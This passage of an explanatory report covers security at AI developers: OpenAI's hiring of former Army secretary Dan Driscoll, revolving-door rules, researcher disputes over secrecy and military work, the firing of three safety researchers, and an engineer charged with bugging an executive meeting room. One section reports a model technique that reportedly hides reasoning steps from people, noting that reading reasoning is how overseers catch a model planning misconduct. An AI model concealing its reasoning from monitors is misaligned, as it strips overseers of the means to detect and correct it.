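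The post is new. OpenAI said that Driscoll would advise its leaders and outside partners on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, with "a particular focus on working with U.S. allies". It said he would also advance "practical modernization initiatives that support the buildout of democratic AI" and help its own teams understand "the operational needs of global national security institutions". None of these duties concerns spies inside OpenAI or protecting its models.

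Reuters did not report Driscoll's start date, manager, pay or projects, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026). Without these details, it is unclear whether he will be a counselor with no staff who gives talks to allied officials, or have the very different role of deciding which armies OpenAI will supply.

Altman explained the hire by saying that the United States had an extraordinary opportunity to help other countries adopt "democratic AI", and that Driscoll would "strengthen American leadership", as quoted in Meduza's *OpenAI hires Dan Driscoll, former US Army secretary* (2026). Driscoll said he was joining to help the United States and its allies use AI responsibly. He said national security needs were changing faster than at any time in fifty years, and that AI would cut through paperwork and get answers to the right people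 sooner.

OpenAI already runs a program that Driscoll could work on. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the program, Daybreak, helps allies and partners defend themselves against cyberattacks and has been opened to Ukraine. Driscoll knows officials in Ukraine. He took the Trump administration's peace plan to Kyiv in November 2025 and joined talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi in early 2026.

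Driscoll had also pushed the Army toward companies like OpenAI. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that, as secretary, he promoted cheap battlefield drones, fewer rules for drone makers and buying commercial software instead of custom-built systems. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was continuing a trend of hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. Lee also said the role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

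Driscoll may have had a conflict of interest before he resigned, because an official who hopes to work for a technology company has a reason to make decisions that technology companies like. The Army's preference for commercial software helps OpenAI, but it also helps hundreds of other firms, and there were good arguments for it long before Driscoll took office. A decision about OpenAI in particular would be more troubling. Federal law requires officials to stay out of matters that affect a company once they start negotiating with it for a job, so the date of Driscoll's first conversation with OpenAI matters, but it is not clear.

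The other possible conflict is in his present work, because Driscoll knows which Army programs have money, which are failing and perhaps what OpenAI's competitors have offered. The law forbids him to disclose competitors' confidential bids before a contract is awarded, but much of the rest is experience he can't leave behind.

### What he may do, and when

Driscoll is a useful test of the revolving-door laws because he recently left a very senior post. The Army secretary is not a member of the Cabinet, so he falls under the one-year ban for senior officials rather than the two-year ban for Cabinet secretaries. Section 1045, the stricter Pentagon rule, almost certainly covers him for two years, because its longer ban includes civilians equivalent to three-star generals and he outranked every general in the Army.

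| What Driscoll may not do for OpenAI | Until |
|---|---|
| Ask the Defense Department for official action on any matter | September 2027 |
| Advise a foreign government on influencing a US decision | September 2027 |
| Lobby senior executive-branch officials on defense matters, or help colleagues prepare to | September 2028 |
| Try to influence federal officials on a contract or other specific matter that was pending under him in his last year | September 2028 |
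| The same, for a specific matter he worked on personally and substantially | For life |

The ban on matters that were pending under him is unusually broad because, as secretary, he was responsible for the whole Army. It should cover practically every Army contract, investigation and dispute open between September 2025 and September 2026, whereas for a colonel who ran one program it might cover a dozen contracts. The ban probably does not cover OpenAI's classified-network agreement, which Michael arranged for the department as a whole.

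None of these rules stopped Driscoll from taking the job. The procurement law that can delay a move to a contractor by a year would have applied only if he had played certain roles in a large OpenAI contract, such as personally deciding to award it.

From his first day, Driscoll is allowed to tell Altman how the Army chooses what to buy and why good products fail there. He may also meet allied defense ministers and lobby Congress. He may approach the Commerce Department about chip exports as long as he did not handle the same specific matter in government.

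Helping OpenAI's teams understand military needs is closer to what section 1045 restricts. Driscoll could give the sales staff a general talk on how a brigade handles its paperwork. Helping them prepare an upcoming pitch to an Army general would probably count as lobbying work under section 1045, even if he didn't attend the meeting. In practice, the two kinds of help can look similar, and the government would rarely see either.

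His focus on allies avoids most of these restrictions. He can help Ukraine use Daybreak to protect its power grid, but until September 2027 he cannot advise the Ukrainian government on how to persuade Washington to pay for it. A company that wanted to hire a former Army secretary immediately and legally might well design a job like this one. But the job also suits someone who spent months negotiating with foreign governments, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI designed it to avoid the restrictions.

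### A strained connection to the Pentagon

Driscoll's departure as Army secretary weakens the suspicion that OpenAI gained a direct line to the Pentagon by appointing him. He resigned on August 31 after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the Army's direction and Hegseth's removal of senior officers, according to *Army Secretary to Step Down After Months of Tension With Hegseth* (Gould, 2026). Rogelberg also reports disagreements over promotions and the scale of modernization. Driscoll's public post gave no reason for leaving.

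Even if the law allowed Driscoll to call Hegseth about a contract, the call might not help. Hiring Driscoll could even have irritated the defense secretary, who had shown with Anthropic that he was willing to act against a supplier that annoyed him.

Driscoll left on better terms with the White House. ABC News' *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns amid tensions with Hegseth* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling him "highly effective" and credits the same spokesperson with saying he advanced Trump's agenda. Such praise is normal when an official resigns, but the administration does not always offer it. More importantly, Driscoll was a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance and, according to Meduza, was considered his protégé.

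The law also mostly allows Driscoll to use that connection. He can't lobby Vance on Pentagon business before September 2028, but he could talk to him now about AI regulation, which is probably worth more to OpenAI than any one Army contract. There is no public evidence that he has done so or that OpenAI asked him to. The two-year bans will have expired by the time the next administration takes office, so they would not restrict Driscoll if Vance or an ally is then in power.

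The appointment therefore suggests that OpenAI wanted to be close to American power in general, rather than just to please the current defense secretary. Altman's talk of American leadership fits that reading. But this is one appointment with vague duties, and by early December 2026 Driscoll had been associated with the company for barely a month.

### Counting the Biden officials

The broadest count of such moves covers the previous administration. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, had identified 98 former senior members of Biden's staff in the AI industry by August 3, 2026, and over 100 a week later.

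To compile the list in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), the Revolving Door Project searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. Its researchers judged seniority from job titles and the scope of the work, then checked careers against professional biographies and government records. This method more easily finds people with public profiles, which former intelligence officers often lack.

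"AI companies" is also a loose description, because the list includes chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies and venture capital firms that invest heavily in AI. Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 22 people under OpenAI, 14 under Anthropic and nine under Meta, so those three developers account for fewer than half of the total.

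Few of the people on the list can be identified as security veterans. The group's newsletter names 13 people. Nine of them, including Mulligan and Baker, qualify if the term is read generously to include anyone from the Defense Department, Homeland Security or the National Security Council. That is about a tenth of the whole list. The real share is probably higher, because the newsletter names only some of the people, but many of the others came from departments such as State, Commerce and the Treasury. All nine of the people listed for Meta came from the State Department or the White House. The newsletter doesn't describe any of the 13 as coming from the CIA, the FBI or the NSA.

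So the count is better evidence that AI companies want people with political and policy experience than that spies are moving into Silicon Valley. It also leaves out everyone who served only under Trump, such as Driscoll and Ball.

The group's explanation is that AI companies are preparing for the next Democratic administration, in which many of these people could return to power. It wants Democrats to keep them out of senior posts, especially those dealing with AI policy or procurement. It also points to the companies' federal lobbying, on which OpenAI spent $2.9 million in the first half of 2026, including payments to outside firms, and Anthropic spent about $5.1 million. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court for much of that time, so heavy lobbying evidently doesn't guarantee a good relationship with the government.

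One reply is that experts pushed out of government have to work somewhere. The Trump administration made deep cuts to the civil service in 2025, and an official who had spent ten years on military technology could not simply wait for the next election. Foreign governments were also recruiting, as the Emirati offer to a displaced Pentagon team showed. Many Americans would prefer that team to work at OpenAI rather than in Abu Dhabi.

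The Revolving Door Project accepts that the cuts may have forced out nonpolitical officials who had planned to stay, but it argues that the private sector is bigger than AI and that AI companies have jobs other than government relations. This is partly fair, but most private jobs suited to a specialist in military AI are at AI developers and defense contractors.

The reply is most convincing for career officials who lost their jobs in 2025. It does not explain OpenAI's early hires, because Mulligan, Baker, Dwyer and Schwartz all joined in 2024, under Biden, before the cuts began. It applies better to Driscoll, since he left after a long conflict with his superior, but a former Army secretary with a law degree and investment experience could have found work in many other places.

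## Conflicts with researchers over secrecy and military work

Employees of AI developers have clashed with their managers over secrecy and over military work, which news reports often conflate. Disputes over secrecy concern who may know what, whom they may tell and how closely the company watches them, while those over military work concern what armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with the models. Someone who objects to one may be comfortable with the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, wanted much tighter security and a close partnership with the US government. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned over OpenAI's Pentagon agreement in 2026, did not publicly complain about access lists.

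### Research habits and need-to-know

Most AI researchers trained in universities, or in company laboratories that worked like them. People there build their reputations by publishing. They show unfinished work to colleagues who might spot a mistake, and they take their methods with them when they change projects. Their employers recruit from any country.

Need-to-know rules interfere with publishing, moving between projects and hiring internationally. A published method helps competitors, a researcher who changes projects knows the secrets of both, and an applicant with family in Beijing or Riyadh takes longer to vet.

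OpenAI had become less open about its research before its best-known security veterans arrived. When it launched in 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In March 2023 it left GPT-4's size and design out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety. Paul Nakasone joined the board 15 months later.

Employees have said little in public about compartmentalized work. One person told the Financial Times in 2025 that in OpenAI's tented projects "you either had everything or nothing", but added that the company had since got better at giving people only the parts they needed. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes other security measures, such as privacy screens for people who work on public transit and training on romantic traps. Staff also have to wipe their whiteboards so that cleaners can't leak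 what is on them. At Anthropic, more than one employee must authorize access to core datasets.

Scientists had the same argument at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. Edward Condon, the laboratory's associate director, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely over such rules. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, accepted fences, guards and mail censorship, but he held a regular colloquium where scientific staff could discuss the whole project. He thought people would solve problems faster and with more enthusiasm if they knew what the problems were for. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a group of young technicians calculated nearly ten times as fast once he was allowed to tell them what the numbers meant. But the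 colloquium was also open to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union. OpenAI's tents are closer to what Groves wanted, while Meta's restricted building is closer to Oppenheimer's compromise if the researchers inside can talk freely.

### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

After a hacker got into OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023, the company told its staff at a meeting that April but did not tell the public or the police. According to Huxiu, OpenAI kept the breach from them because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and executives did not believe a foreign government was involved. But the hacker did take design details, and the FBI could have helped check whether the executives were right.

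Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI later that year, on the team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. He wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and the methods behind them from foreign spies. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few executives, most of whom called it helpful. After what he called a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to some board members.

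He said that the board then pressed executives about security and that the executives were very unhappy with him. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he received a formal warning from human resources. According to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*, he also said the department called worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party racist and unconstructive.

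It is unclear which incident prompted him to go to the board. Huxiu places the memo after the forum intrusion, but OpenAI told the New York Times that it had dealt with that intrusion and informed the board before he joined. If both he and the company are right, there was a second incident, which OpenAI has not described.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that both were fired for alleged leaking, but did not know what either man was accused of leaking. Little is known about Izmailov's case even now.

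Aschenbrenner said he wrote a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require, and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. "That's the leak," he said, as quoted by NDTV. OpenAI found the document when it searched his computer. He said he had removed anything sensitive before sharing it, and that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider that a secret, because OpenAI had publicly given his team a four-year deadline in 2023. He also said the company had questioned him about his team's loyalty and told him the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

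An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they did not lead to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether it contained anything confidential and whether the memo counted against him. The memo may have mattered even if the document was a breach, because a company can dismiss one person for a breach that it would forgive in someone it trusted more. Most of the details come from Aschenbrenner, who had an interest in how people saw his dismissal, but OpenAI has not published evidence that contradicts them.

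His case shows that researchers and security staff do not always disagree. Two months after his dismissal, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that went viral. He later turned its forecasts into an investment strategy for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). The essay calls for strict vetting of staff, computers cut off from outside networks, and secure rooms like those where officials read classified documents. Many former intelligence officers would support most of these measures.

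Other researchers also wanted more security. After resigning, Leike published a list of neglected subjects that included security and confidentiality, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). AsiaOne reported that OpenAI employees had also warned for years about lapses in operational security.

A former FBI agent in OpenAI's security department might have fully agreed with Aschenbrenner's memo and still opened a case about the brainstorming document. The company employed at least two former FBI agents by then, but it is not known whether they took part. Nakasone joined two months after the dismissal, and Aristedes Mahairas, the head of corporate security, joined 16 months after it.

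### Three safety researchers and a leak investigation

On September 1, 2026, The Information described a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning steps less visible to people. Safety researchers care about this because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it is planning something it shouldn't.

OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says that the security team called Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety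 researcher, partly in messages set to disappear. Huxiu writes that the security team opened the phones, which sounds more like a seizure than a request the researchers could refuse, though they might have lost their jobs for refusing.

OpenAI dismissed all three on October 1. They say that the company gave each of them a different reason.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher heard | Researcher's reply |
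|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI asked to examine the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Investigating the break-in; working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
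| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and IT did not remove it when she asked |

On October 8 the fired researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, and said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a passage from the letter stating that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

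OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the three on the need for outside evaluators and for models that people can monitor. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The word "beyond" suggests that some of it involved that work, which fits what Korbak says he heard.

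OpenAI has not said what information was involved. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, according to Bloomberg, some of it related to the architecture of the company's infrastructure. A thief would find such information useful, but it is harder to see why an outside safety researcher would need it. Disappearing messages also prevent the company from checking what its employees sent.

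On the other hand, Korbak says he received nothing in writing and no example of what he had done wrong. OpenAI could have given him an example privately without revealing any secrets. Wang's explanation should be easy to confirm or refute, because the IT department would normally have a record of her request. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed the three employees because they were careless or because they were inconvenient.

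The problem would remain even if everyone had acted in good faith. Outsiders need to know something about how Astra reasons to judge whether people can still monitor it, and a competitor would want the same information. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, examine the Hugging Face break-in for six days, which critics said was too little time, with too little access. Someone at OpenAI had to decide what to tell them, question by question. Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Under ordinary need-to-know rules, it is safest to refuse most questions, but an investigation would be worthless if the company refused them all.

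The security team's use of interviews, phones and chat histories resembles the work described in OpenAI's advertisements for investigators, so former agents may well have taken part, but no public account names the people who asked for the phones. Korbak says that the head of safety, not someone from security, told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. Even if veterans gathered the evidence, executives interpreted it and chose dismissal over a warning.

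Nakasone has a more definite connection to the case because he sits on the Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers partly addressed their letter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). His career has given him more experience than most people in telling a leak from a legitimate warning, and more reason to dislike leaks. It is not publicly known what he or the committee did with the letter.

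### Monitoring and whistleblowers

Software that detects employees copying files for a competitor will also detect whistleblowers copying them for a regulator. Investigators looking for a spy may therefore expose a whistleblower, and employees who expect this may decide not to report concerns.

Before OpenAI expanded its counterintelligence staff, it had a poor record of letting employees criticize it. Until May 2024, departing employees could lose their vested shares under its exit agreements if they criticized the company. Sam Altman apologized when this became public, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

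On June 4, 2024, the day Aschenbrenner's interview appeared, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. They asked developers for four commitments:

1. Do not enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
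2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. Support a culture of open criticism.
4. Do not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter acknowledged that companies may protect trade secrets. A security department could accept the first three requests, though it would want to know who belonged to the expert organization. The fourth is much harder to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed, and the company can't undo the disclosure if the employee is wrong.

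In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office that summer, senators asked OpenAI about its policies against retaliation and who its whistleblower channels reported to. They also cited the news report on the 2023 intrusion, so they were asking the company both to keep secrets better and to treat people who reveal problems better. These requests are reasonable, but it is hard for the same staff to meet both.

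California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI employees more protection. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague who can investigate the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

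Aschenbrenner would have a stronger claim to protection for his memo under SB 53 than he had in 2023. The law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and penalizes them for breaking the rules they publish, though weak security is not itself illegal. An employee who worked on such risks and reported that the company was breaking its rules would have a good claim to protection. The law would not protect Aschenbrenner for the brainstorming document, because he shared it with outsiders.

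The same limit applies to the dismissals of 2026. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, responding to this kind of argument. Bullock said that California protects employees who report internally or to the government, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right.

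Bullock is probably right about the law, but "whistleblowing" does not quite describe what Korbak did, because OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR. He complains that the company punished him for doing his job, and a whistleblower law would not settle that even if it covered outside groups.

An employee with evidence of a serious danger could instead have taken it to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over cybersecurity incidents in the same week as the dismissals. But an employee whose phone the company might ask to see could hesitate to contact his office, because a phone that holds a chat with Greenblatt could also hold one with a lawyer, a reporter or Bonta's staff. California generally bars employers from demanding access to personal accounts and messages, with an exception for messages that they reasonably believe are relevant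 to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI's request may well have fallen under that exception.

Former federal agents should know a way to reduce this risk. When the Justice Department seizes a suspect's files, it often has a separate "filter team" remove conversations with lawyers before investigators see anything. An AI developer could give the phone to an outside law firm, which would pass on only messages about the suspected leak. It is not clear whether OpenAI did anything similar.

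There is little evidence so far that OpenAI's investigation has frightened people. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", but they have a grievance and no longer work there. NPR reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, so many were willing to dissent in public before the dismissals. A large drop in signatures on the next such letter would be better evidence of fear, although employees might also have changed their minds.

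### Suspicion by nationality

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Al-Forjan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Within days, *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026) raised the broader question of spying by foreign workers.

The US industry depends on Chinese researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked where AI talent comes from, estimated that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. If a developer stopped hiring Chinese researchers, the loss of skill would far outweigh the gain in security.

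Nationality is also a poor way to find a spy. If a company has 3,000 foreign-born employees and three of them are working for another government, an investigator who treats foreign birth as grounds for suspicion has 2,997 innocent people to clear, and may overlook an American employee who took a bribe. It is still reasonable to ask whether a foreign state could pressure an employee through relatives, since some states do this. The question is more useful and fairer when the company asks it to help the employee rather than to build a case.

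From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department and the FBI pursued economic espionage and theft of research under the China Initiative. Several cases against scientists of Chinese origin collapsed, including one against Gang Chen of MIT, and the department ended the program after concluding that it had helped create a perception of bias. A former counterintelligence agent who joined an AI developer might have learned from those failures or might still hold the assumptions that led to them.

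The reported response to Aschenbrenner's memo, a charge of racism from human resources, had the opposite fault. Worrying about what the Chinese government does is different from suspecting colleagues who come from China, and a company that can't tell the two apart will struggle to discuss its most capable adversary. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, called the charge totally absurd. However, only Aschenbrenner's side of the conversation is public, and human resources may have been reacting to particular wording.

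Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in employees' activity and access to documents, according to The Korea Daily. A system like this can examine everyone's behavior in the same way, but people still decide which alerts to investigate and whom to interview.

US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but it lets them require citizenship where a law or government contract demands it. Normally, only US citizens can hold a security clearance. As OpenAI and Anthropic take on more classified work, they will have more jobs that their foreign researchers can't do, even if nobody suspects those researchers of anything.

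### Protests over military work

The best-known protest took place at Google in 2018. Employees learned that the company was helping Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone video. About 4,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025.

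Eight years later, employees were defending limits on military work more than opposing the work itself. In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their executives to refuse to let their models be used for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight. By February 27, the letter had more than 300 signatures from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon that night.

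Over the next few days, current and former OpenAI employees criticized the agreement on social media because it seemed to accept at least some of the terms that Anthropic had rejected. Users objected too, and The Information reported a surge in people deleting ChatGPT from their phones. Boaz Barak, a researcher who has worked on safety, joined Altman and Katrina Mulligan in explaining the deal to staff. Employees probably helped bring about the March 2 amendment on domestic surveillance, but OpenAI was also facing angry customers and an unflattering comparison with Anthropic.

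Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned on March 7. She said that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". She called this mainly a governance problem, because OpenAI had rushed out the announcement before defining the limits. Two days later, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

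These protests were smaller than the one at Google and achieved less. OpenAI changed a clause but kept the agreement. Comparing the raw numbers is a little unfair, since Google had more than ten times as many employees in 2018 as OpenAI had in early 2026. The demands in the later letter were also smaller, and a company could meet many of them without giving up military customers.

Security veterans had little to do with starting either dispute. Google's executives took on Maven, and Altman accepted the Pentagon's offer. Kalinowski objected to how quickly OpenAI's leaders had acted. Mulligan visibly helped persuade employees to accept the decision, and she and her colleagues had spent two years building the government business that made it attractive. But the Pentagon needed a replacement for Anthropic that week and would have had the same reason to approach Altman even if OpenAI had never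 hired any former Pentagon officials.

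## The bugged meeting room at OpenAI and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive

Security veterans mostly took no part in the protests over military work. Stopping spies is much closer to what companies say they hire them for, and two cases from the autumn of 2026 give some evidence of how well they can do it. At OpenAI, staff found a recorder in an executive meeting room, and the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers. At Nvidia, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nobody has proved espionage in either case.

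### The recorder behind the television

The engineer is Abdulrahman Alfozan (the Justice Department's spelling), a 35-year-old Saudi who has been a legal resident of the United States since 2020. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 after five years at Meta and worked on its platform for AI agents. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

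The table combines the main public accounts of the allegations: the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) and two Fortune articles, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) and *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026).

| Date (2026) | What prosecutors and OpenAI say happened |
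|---|---|
| About mid-August | Alfozan asks an internal AI agent which rooms hold six or more people and where executives and outside partners meet |
| September | Cameras record him near the executive meeting room on ten different days |
| September 24–30 | Someone uses a chatbot account linked to his wife to design an encrypted recorder |
| September 28 | He is near the room from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m.; the recorder's software dates from the same day |
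| September 30 | OpenAI's staff find the recorder |
| October 5 | A camera films him looking behind the television; staff find a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and ID |
| October 9 | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI dismisses him |

The complaint does not charge his wife. Investigators connected her chatbot account to him because it referred to his account and shared identifiers and internet addresses with it.

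The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a slot for a memory card, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* found the same model on its maker's website for $14. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, which is compatible with the low price because the effort was in the software. The chatbot prompts included requests for continuous recording, live listening, an encrypted card and a USB connection that drew only power, presumably so that the television would not register a new device.

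### What it could have recorded

If the dates are right, the recorder was in place at most from a Monday afternoon until sometime that Wednesday. Nobody has established that it captured any conversation. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files, and an FBI agent said in an affidavit only that they may have been encrypted. Prosecutors may not need a recording, since the charge also covers an attempt.

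Even two days of bugging could have been damaging because of the room chosen. Only executives and their assistants could book it, and they used it for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. According to the complaint, people there often discussed unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with the government. A microphone can pick up which research direction a company has just abandoned, which a competitor might pay a lot to know, although it can't be used to steal model weights.

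The device could have collected far more if it had been left in place. It drew power from the television, so it had no battery to run down, and an ordinary 32-gigabyte card holds more than 250 hours of speech.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, and neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak by the time of the arrest. This is more reassuring about the weights than about the conversations. OpenAI also said that the device could transfer data in a way designed to evade monitoring. If the live-listening feature worked, somebody nearby could have heard a meeting without coming back for the card.

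The number of recorders is also unclear. The prompts mention a second and then a third, but staff found only two, one behind the television and one in the bag. The third may never have existed.

### A failure and a catch

OpenAI's controls arguably failed. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room, but prosecutors say he did so at least twice. OpenAI has not explained whether a lock should have stopped him or only a rule about who could book the room. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. For weeks beforehand, Alfozan had allegedly used the company's AI agent to find out where its leaders met, and OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether those queries had set off an alert.

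An alert might not have helped much. New employees often ask where meetings are, and software that flagged every such question would give investigators too many innocent people to check. Walking past a door for ten days also looks suspicious only in hindsight.

Better vetting probably wouldn't have stopped Alfozan either. He had degrees from MIT and Berkeley and a long record at another large technology company. He joined a month before Aristedes Mahairas, the FBI veteran who runs corporate security, so Mahairas had no part in hiring him.

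The counterargument is that OpenAI's staff caught the device quickly. The company's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which looks for hidden microphones and cameras, found the recorder during a sweep of the room. Governments developed these methods and have often been much slower to find devices. A Soviet listening device inside a carved wooden seal hung in the American ambassador's Moscow residence for seven years before anyone found it in 1952.

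How much credit the team deserves depends on how often it sweeps, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If someone plants a recorder on a random day, a team that checks the room every month has about a one-in-fifteen chance of finding it within two days. With weekly checks, the chance is about two in seven, and with checks every other day, the team is nearly certain to find it. So either OpenAI sweeps its most sensitive rooms very often, something prompted the team to look, or the team was lucky.

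It isn't publicly known whether anyone on that team came from the government. OpenAI said its own AI models had helped staff understand the device and work out who had planted it.

The company then called the FBI and worked with it on the timing of Alfozan's dismissal to avoid disrupting the investigation. During those nine days OpenAI placed him on leave, suspended his network access, took back his equipment and restricted where he could go, although the exact dates are unclear.

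Forlini describes the suspect's return to the room on October 5 as a continued breakdown in security, but it may have been allowed in order to gather evidence. Investigators often leave a suspect alone for a few days for that purpose. The recorder was gone by then, a new camera was running, and the footage of him checking behind the television is some of the strongest evidence in the case. But he allegedly had a second recorder in the building that day, so a trap would have carried a real risk. He collected the bag from lost and found the next day and reported a credit card, cash, headphones and other items stolen, but not the recorder, which security staff had removed.

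### The Saudi connection

The complaint does not accuse Alfozan of spying for anyone. But in the Justice Department's announcement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why winning the global race for "super intelligence" mattered to national security, and spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats.

Prosecutors raised the foreign connection five days later, when they argued against bail. They wrote that he may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, "or both", according to the filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) reports that his LinkedIn profile listed him as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, a Saudi investment firm, so the business motive is at least possible.

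The alleged contact was with a member of the Saudi royal family whom prosecutors have not named. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, says the two exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026. The royal wanted Alfozan to come home to work on a planned AI project and wrote in May that "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

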